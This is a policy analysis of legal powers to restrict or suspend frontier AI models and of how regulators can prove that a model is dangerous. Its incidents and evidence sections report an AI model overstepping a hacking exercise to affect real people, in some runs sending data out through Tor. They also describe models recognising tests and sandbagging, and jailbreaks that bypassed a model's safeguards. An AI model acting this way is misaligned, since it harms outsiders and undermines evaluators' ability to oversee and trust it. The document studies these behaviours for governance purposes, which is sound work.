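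The version of New York's RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 borrows much of SB 53, including its revenue and computing thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes its definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", which is hard to apply to a capability that nobody foresaw. The act requires developers to report incidents sooner than SB 53 does. They must notify the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York*. The act doesn't let the department stop a model after receiving a report.

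### Federal action in 2026

President Trump had issued an executive order on AI by June 2026, but it did not make testing mandatory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it should, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

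On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord may still matter in court, because a company that breaks a public promise risks a deception claim.

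Congress did no more, and bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance a "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the attempt failed, and *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (Fox News, 2026) described the dispute among Republicans. Two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

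### Adapting older federal laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices even if the company has broken no other rule. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition after the FTC alleged that the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. This is probably the nearest American precedent for restricting an AI system under a general standard.

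A frontier model is a harder case, because the worst harm may come from what its users do to other people. The FTC relied on this kind of harm in its case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A settlement in 2024 barred the company from selling the tool. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside and concluded that its complaint had not met the legal test.

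Emergency economic law is stronger but mostly covers foreign threats. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. In 2024 the Commerce Department used powers based on this act to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. The department relied on the risk to national security and did not have to show that the software had failed a standard. It could probably do the same to a Chinese model. The act would not cover a model built in the United States unless the government could trace the threat to foreigners, such as hackers abroad using it. Export controls could keep the model from foreign customers, but Americans could still use it.

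The act also exempts "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and a provider would argue that the exemption covers a model's answers and perhaps the model itself. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency uses an old law for a decision of vast economic and political significance. Halting a leading AI model would probably count as such a decision.

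Current American law provides almost no power to restrict a frontier AI model that meets every written requirement. The FTC might restrict a compliant model that was hurting its own customers, and the Commerce Department might ban a foreign one, but neither has a dependable way to stop an American model when tests suggest it could cause a disaster.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State courts can do more, but only if a state has time for a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", an old legal category for conduct that endangers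 or disturbs a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

Public nuisance law partly serves the purpose of a general safety duty. Bonta doesn't need a statute on how to isolate AI agents during a test. His claim also doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had put the model on the market, whereas the EU has to argue about whether its AI Act covers testing. If he wins, the court can write an order that addresses the company's specific failings.

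The weakness is that the state has to show what the company knew. In California's main modern case, over lead paint, an appeals court held manufacturers liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. Bonta's office therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

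OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first point could hurt its defence, because a danger that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. But a provider could honestly say it didn't know about an unexpected capability, at least until an incident or test first revealed it.

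Bonta also sued late, filing 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and any hearing on the merits would come later still. A judge can issue a preliminary order sooner than a final one, but must first consider whether the state is likely to win. The lead paint case lasted from 2000, when local governments sued, until the companies settled in 2019.

### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

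No British authority can order a developer to withdraw a frontier model just because it is dangerous. The AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation and has no statutory power over them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service under the Online Safety Act 2023, but the act covers only certain services, and Ofcom generally has to show that the provider breached a legal duty. Under regulations from 2005, local officials can have dangerous consumer goods withdrawn even if the goods meet the relevant standards, but ministers wrote those regulations with physical products in mind. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. A pact would not by itself give a British regulator new powers.

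In China the main authority is the Cyberspace Administration. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion, so the assessment works much like a licence. The administration can order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. These measures formally require a breach, but the duties to protect national security and social stability are so broad that the administration can usually find a breach. Its rules for generative AI exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. In a major security incident, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area, whether or not any provider is at fault.

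South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT may investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. This duty is broad enough to cover some dangers that aren't listed in any rule. But the ministry has no separate power over a company that has met this duty, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Informal pressure may achieve more. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice, and resumed them about two months later.

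### Amodei's plan

The best-known proposal for a new American power comes from the head of a company that it would restrict. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation with five elements:

- mandatory risk assessments

- outside testing and auditing

- evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's

- a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI

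- control over the pace of frontier development

VandeHei and Allen reported that the plan would let the government block the training or release of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

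A power to block training would go further than anything in the EU's AI Act, which deals mainly with models on the market. It could stop a dangerous model before there was a copy to steal or misuse. But the authority would have little evidence, because it couldn't test the model before it was trained. It would have to extrapolate from earlier models, or stop the training partway through and test the partly trained model.

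The grounds for blocking a model also matter. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If Congress let an authority block a model only for failing those tests, the law would add written requirements but would not be a residual risk clause. The authority could not block a model that passed all four tests, even if the model could crash a stock market.

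David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4%.

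Legislators can answer much of this with a threshold like SB 53's, which exempts most small developers from the costliest duties. But that leaves a gap, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note. Sacks's argument is also stronger against audits and in-house evaluators, which cost money every year, than against a blocking power, which costs a company little until an authority uses it. The leading labs would probably be the first targets of that power, but they might still try to turn it against their competitors, for example by persuading the authority that downloadable models are too dangerous to allow.

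Critics on the left share the suspicion of Anthropic but want regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that none was needed, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the law, but it doesn't show that the power is a bad idea.

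Some safety advocates think Anthropic asks for too little. A draft federal bill leaked in October after the company had shared it with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether and how to put its new ideas on pacing into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that circulating such a draft signalled that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise.

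*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That describes Washington better than the industry, since OpenAI's founders published their own call for shared limits on the same day. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the White House could still resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

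### Should the power be open-ended?

The main argument for an open-ended power is that rules arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something transformative in the years Congress may need to act. New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law will not apply until January 2027, and then without its most important safety rule. Amodei also conceded that good policy was hard to design before anyone knew what form AI's effects would take. This favours a broad power over a longer list of requirements, because legislators can create the power without predicting the next danger.

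Opponents reply that companies could not know in advance what would get a model restricted. A provider might spend billions of dollars on training and then lose the product over a danger not specified in any law. Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by defining how much harm counts, as New York's original ban did with its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They can also let the authority stop a model without fining the company for releasing it, which is roughly how R33 treats the maker of a compliant heater. American courts would require some definition because Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted phrases as vague as "public interest", so "unreasonable risk of critical harm" would probably pass.

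Political misuse is a more serious worry. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic went to court. A government with an open-ended power over AI could punish a company for a policy dispute, or for a chatbot whose answers it disliked, and call the problem safety. The drafting can make this harder:

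- The law can exclude lawful speech as a ground for restriction.

- It can require a finding of danger from experts whom the government can't easily dismiss.

- It can make the authority publish its reasons, so that a court can compare them with the evidence. Officials would have to keep some details secret if the danger involved weapons, but judges could read those in private.

European authorities have had open-ended powers over consumer goods for years without obvious political abuse. That is only mildly reassuring for AI models because, unlike most consumer goods, they produce text that politicians may care about.

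An authority may also lack the expertise to judge a model. It might then restrict a harmless one or, perhaps more likely, accept the provider's assurances about a dangerous one. Requiring an expert finding helps with this too, but only if the experts are independent, and many of the best evaluators work for the labs or depend on them for access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they are funded. Evaluators placed inside the companies would already know a model well when a crisis began, but they might come to share the companies' views.

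The power could also deter investment, especially if an order had no end date. A company might face a 2% chance each year of an order that stops all its sales. If the order expires after three months, the expected loss is 2% of a quarter of a year's revenue, or 0.5% of annual revenue. If such orders last two years on average, the expected loss is 4%. An expiry date matters a lot to investors, although the actual loss from a three-month order would be higher in a market where customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon.

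These protections take time, and a dangerous model may cause harm before they are complete. One compromise is to let the head of the authority sign an order on limited evidence that lasts perhaps 14 days. Extending it would require the expert finding and published reasons, and the provider could ask a court for a fast ruling from the first day. The US health secretary has a similar emergency power over drugs. Secretaries have apparently used it to suspend only one drug, phenformin, so legislators should worry that officials may never use such a power, as well as that they may abuse it.

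## Proving a danger that comes from an unforeseen capability

However broad its powers, an authority has to show that the particular model it wants to restrict is dangerous. In the earlier example of a model that can coordinate trading accounts well enough to crash a stock market, the authority would need to show that the model has this ability, that people could use it in the version on sale, and that serious harm would probably follow. No single kind of evidence proves all three points, and most kinds help only after somebody has thought of the danger.

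### Capability tests

In a capability test, evaluators give a model a task and count how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

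AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. The models had no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20, so AISI can be fairly confident only that the rate is above 78%. This uncertainty hardly matters to a regulator, because an attacker needs to get in only once.

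The test conditions matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An authority would need separate evidence about the public version, and OpenAI's *path to astra* gives some. In the company's tests with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so this is only a rough guide to the protection a refusal rate gives.

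Zero Energy also tested for a danger that everyone already had in mind, though the speed of progress surprised AISI. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. A perfect score on a hacking test would not show what a model could do in stock markets. To find an ability that nobody has named, evaluators have to try many kinds of task without a fixed idea of what they will find. They may well miss it, but if they find something, other evaluators can repeat the demonstration, which makes it strong evidence.

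### Trials with human users

To find out what a person could do with a model's help, researchers can run a controlled trial, as they would for a medicine. Testing the model alone doesn't show this. Hong and colleagues report such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. In a real laboratory, both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

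Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a fairly large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models might have nearly doubled the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

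The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results suggest that these models may have helped novices a little but did not make them competent virologists.

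A trial like this is the best way to show that a model makes a difference, because the comparison group shows what people can do without it. It is also slow, and by the time the results came out, about half a year after the trial, developers had released stronger models. The researchers also had to choose which danger to test before they could recruit anyone, so a trial can confirm an existing suspicion about an unforeseen capability but will rarely lead to a new one.

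### Incidents and logs

Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

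AISI discovered this because its ordinary security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The exercise itself was not designed to detect it. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. Because AISI knew how many runs there had been, it could calculate a rate of nine in 43, or 21%. The true rate under the same conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. Those conditions included open internet access and disabled safeguards, so the figure doesn't apply to the public product.

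Logs of a model's actions are most useful in retrospect. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude got into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission only while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

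Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude could miss incidents if it shares the blind spots of the Claude model it is reviewing.

Anthropic knew what it was looking for. Before anyone suspected the trading model was dangerous, a monitoring system built to catch hackers and weapon-makers would probably not have flagged polite questions about share prices. Once a researcher had demonstrated the danger, the provider could search its records to see whether anyone had already tried to exploit it, which a car company can't do with journeys nobody recorded.

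### The provider's own risk reports

Providers usually know more about their models than anyone else, and some now publish long assessments of the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that the list is not exhaustive. A provider can therefore argue that every danger it names is small without considering others, such as a stock market crash.

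An authority might find the section on limitations more useful, because Anthropic acknowledges there that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A company that has written this down will find it harder to claim later that a sudden change was unforeseeable.

METR has checked parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave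 less weight to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The reason a model was judged safe matters more to a regulator than the judgment itself. If the model is safe because it isn't very capable, the finding may not hold for the next model, and an authority would be wrong to treat it as evidence of good safeguards.

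METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. For the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them. An authority with a legal right to see the unredacted evidence should use that right, but may still find the evidence hard to judge, because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

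### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose evaluators run 300 independent trials and the model never does anything dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous behaviour is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 1 in 100. At that rate, the model would behave dangerously about 10,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials with no dangerous behaviour.

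The same arithmetic applies to medicines regulation, as the vaccine trials showed. But it assumes that the trials resemble real use, and trials of AI models often don't. If only one request in 10,000 involves the dangerous ability, a random sample of 300 requests has a 97% chance of containing no such request.

People who want to misuse a model also choose their requests deliberately. Suppose a certain kind of request gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who try it 300 times have a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and can improve the odds by learning from each failure. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly rewording harmful requests, without changing their meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

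A test may also miss a dangerous capability because of weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. A model may fail a task because evaluators gave it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools, and a more patient user may later get it to succeed.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way to account for this, which he calls cumulative red-team hours:

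Weighted hours = hours of expert testing × independence of the testers × level of access

The last two factors are at most 1. Mehta assigns a weight of 1 to full access to a model's internals and 0.2 to access through an ordinary public interface, so 1,000 hours of fully independent testing through the interface would count as 200. He describes the weights as placeholders, but the idea is still useful to an authority, because a provider that cites 1,000 hours of clean tests should have to explain who did the testing and what they could see. Mehta also cautions that a high total only reduces uncertainty and doesn't make a model safe.

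More trials won't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. It may then behave better than usual or deliberately underperform, and researchers call the latter sandbagging. Mehta cites evidence of both test recognition and sandbagging in frontier models. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers installed that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

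*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI replayed its July incident with newer Claude models. The newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may just be better at recognizing a test, and three million trials without an attack would not show which.

These problems weaken a positive result less than a negative one. If evaluators can get a model to crash a realistic simulated market and others can repeat the result, the model has that ability, no matter how many earlier testers failed to find it.

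### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

An authority can use the record of weaker models to predict what a stronger one will do if abilities improve smoothly, and it is fair to expect a provider to do the same. But if abilities appear all at once, a clean record for the last model is little evidence of how the next will behave.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. In simple arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

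Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Researchers had marked a sum as right only if every digit was correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for closer answers, the improvement was smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing or close to it. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing harsh metrics.

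The same effect could arise in a cyberattack with 32 steps. The table assumes that every step is equally hard and that the attack ends at the first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

AISI has a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones, which it thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that the model completed 22 steps on average and that the next best model had already averaged 16. The ability to complete the whole break-in therefore appeared suddenly, but the number of steps models could complete had been growing for some time.

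The Zero Energy result looks more like a true jump, since one generation always failed and the next always succeeded, but another test of the same two models makes this less clear. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to give them 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a large rise for one generation, but much smaller than a change from solving none to solving all. The Zero Energy range probably made the change look more sudden than it was, because it gave no credit to a model that got halfway.

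Some jumps may still be real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even under smoother metrics, models did no better than guessing until their general ability to predict text reached a certain level. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the usual middle position, which is that developers can roughly forecast what a bigger model will do, but unpredicted abilities occasionally appear.

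A smooth trend can also surprise people by getting steeper. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing from November 2023, found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. By May 2026, AISI's estimates for hacking exceeded its earlier projections. They were consistent with METR's finding that ability in software engineering had been doubling every 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much a forecast depends on the doubling time. Performance that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while performance that doubles every 4.2 months grows 7.2-fold.

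Even if skill improves gradually, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, harm can be all-or-nothing. A company may lose little to an intruder who gets stuck at step 16 and everything to one who finishes, so the sudden rise in complete break-ins is a real rise in danger. But if finer measurements would have shown the ability coming, a provider that didn't take them has a weak excuse for being surprised.

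The dispute covers only abilities that someone was measuring. An ability can grow slowly for years and still be unforeseen if nobody thought to test for it.

### What authorities lack and what they gain

The most awkward difference from aviation or medicine is that frontier AI has no unit of exposure like the flight hour. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because Anthropic had added huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work. To get a meaningful rate, an authority would have to count only the occasions when the model had both the opportunity and some reason to do harm, and the authority can't define those occasions until it understands the danger.

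Models also change too quickly to build up a long record. An airliner's design stays much the same for decades, and changes to it need approval. According to a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May, while the earlier version had finished it in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that big more than a third of the time, so the update may have made no difference. But a regulator can't assume that, and would have to repeat important tests whenever the provider changes the model or connects it to new tools. AISI ran Zero Energy in November on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so even that result may not apply exactly to the version customers got.

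Compulsory reporting is less complete for AI than for medicines. Mehta would put two American agencies in charge of AI incident reports, one responsible for export controls and the other for AI standards, but neither has the power to demand them. The EU and California require some reports, but mainly of incidents, and a newly discovered capability may not count as one.

Unlike drug and aviation regulators, the authority can copy the product and test it as often as it likes without endangering patients or passengers, provided the test environment is secure. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 come to about $2,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of Valneva's unfinished trial with 10,000 people. The advantage shrinks for long tasks, because three million runs at $168 each would cost about $500 million, while three million short questions at one cent each would cost $30,000.

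An authority can also replay an incident and change one thing at a time. When AISI replayed the July incident, it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and the model attacked just as often. This counts against the innocent explanation that the model had mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. Air accident investigators can rerun a flight in a simulator, but they can't put the same crew back in the same situation with one fact changed.

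## Choosing a restriction that works on a model: a worked case

Once an authority can show that a model is dangerous, it has to find a restriction that reduces the danger without causing more damage than it prevents. The case in this section is invented and set in the EU. A real American case from June 2026 helps with the timing.

A company sells access to a model that runs only on its own servers. The model has been on sale for 60 days and has 20 million users in the EU. The company tested it for the four risks that the Code of Practice names, searched for others, and on paper has complied with the AI Act. Then a university researcher shows the AI Office that the model can help one person seriously harm thousands of strangers if it works unattended for several hours with internet access. The company's risk assessment doesn't cover this ability.

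### A real suspension: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either version.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Export controls can therefore cut off Americans' access to an American model, even though they formally restrict only foreigners.

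Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

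People already knew that models could hack, so the capability wasn't unforeseen. The case is useful mainly because it shows how quickly a government can shut down a hosted model and how long a repair might take.

### Days 1 to 4: checking the signal

The AI Office first repeats the researcher's demonstration on the public version of the model, because acting on the researcher's word alone and being wrong would damage its credibility in the next case. Repeating the demonstration takes a few days and costs little. The Office also starts a formal evaluation with access to the model's internals, which may take months.

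The office should also give the same task to rival models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an older model can do the same thing, restricting this one protects almost nobody. Anthropic says it found in June that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The government's letter contained no evidence to compare with the company's account.

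In the invented case, no other public model succeeds.

### Day 5: five options

The durations below are estimates. They draw on the June case, the medicine and pesticide cases, and the steps that the AI Act requires.

| Option | Time to take effect | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | 1–5 days | Needs no legal finding | The provider can refuse |
| Limits on functions or users | Hours for an existing setting, 2–3 weeks for a new filter | Most people keep the model | Some misuse gets through |
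| Binding commitments | 1–3 months | Enforceable, with no finding of a breach | The provider has to offer them |
| Suspension of access | Hours after an order | Stops all public use of a hosted model | Every user loses access |
| Withdrawal | 4–13 months | Lasting | Needs the strongest case |

A regulator would naturally start with an informal request. In June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, had reportedly resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily before the order came, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Sarepta took three days to agree to the FDA's request, but it too knew that the agency could take harsher action.

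The AI Office's threat is weaker because an immediate EU order to suspend the model, called an interim measure, requires signs of a breach, and this provider seems to have complied. The office would have to argue that the provider's testing fell short of the state of the art, and losing that argument in court would be uncomfortable for the office.

So the office asks for a restriction the provider can accept. The ability depends on long unattended runs, which the provider can cap at one hour by changing a setting. The provider agrees to impose the cap the same day for everyone except business customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Meanwhile, it starts training a filter.

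If the provider had refused, the office could have negotiated over binding commitments or asked for mitigation after an evaluation. Both are slow, so the office would have had to choose between a risky interim measure and several weeks without a restriction. A public warning might help pressure the provider, as one did with Peloton, but it would also tell potential attackers which model to use.

### Is the restriction proportionate?

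EU law requires a restriction to be proportionate. The Court of Justice set out the test in *Fedesa*, a 1990 case in which it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. The test has three parts:

- **Suitable:** the restriction has to help achieve its aim. EU courts also ask whether the authority pursues the aim consistently, so it would need a good reason to restrict one model and ignore an equally dangerous rival.

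- **Necessary:** no milder measure would work equally well.

- **Not excessive:** the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

The one-hour cap is suitable because it interrupts the long runs that make the ability dangerous. It is probably necessary too, since a warning to users would not stop anyone who meant harm. It isn't excessive if most customers rarely need longer runs and those who do can get approval quickly.

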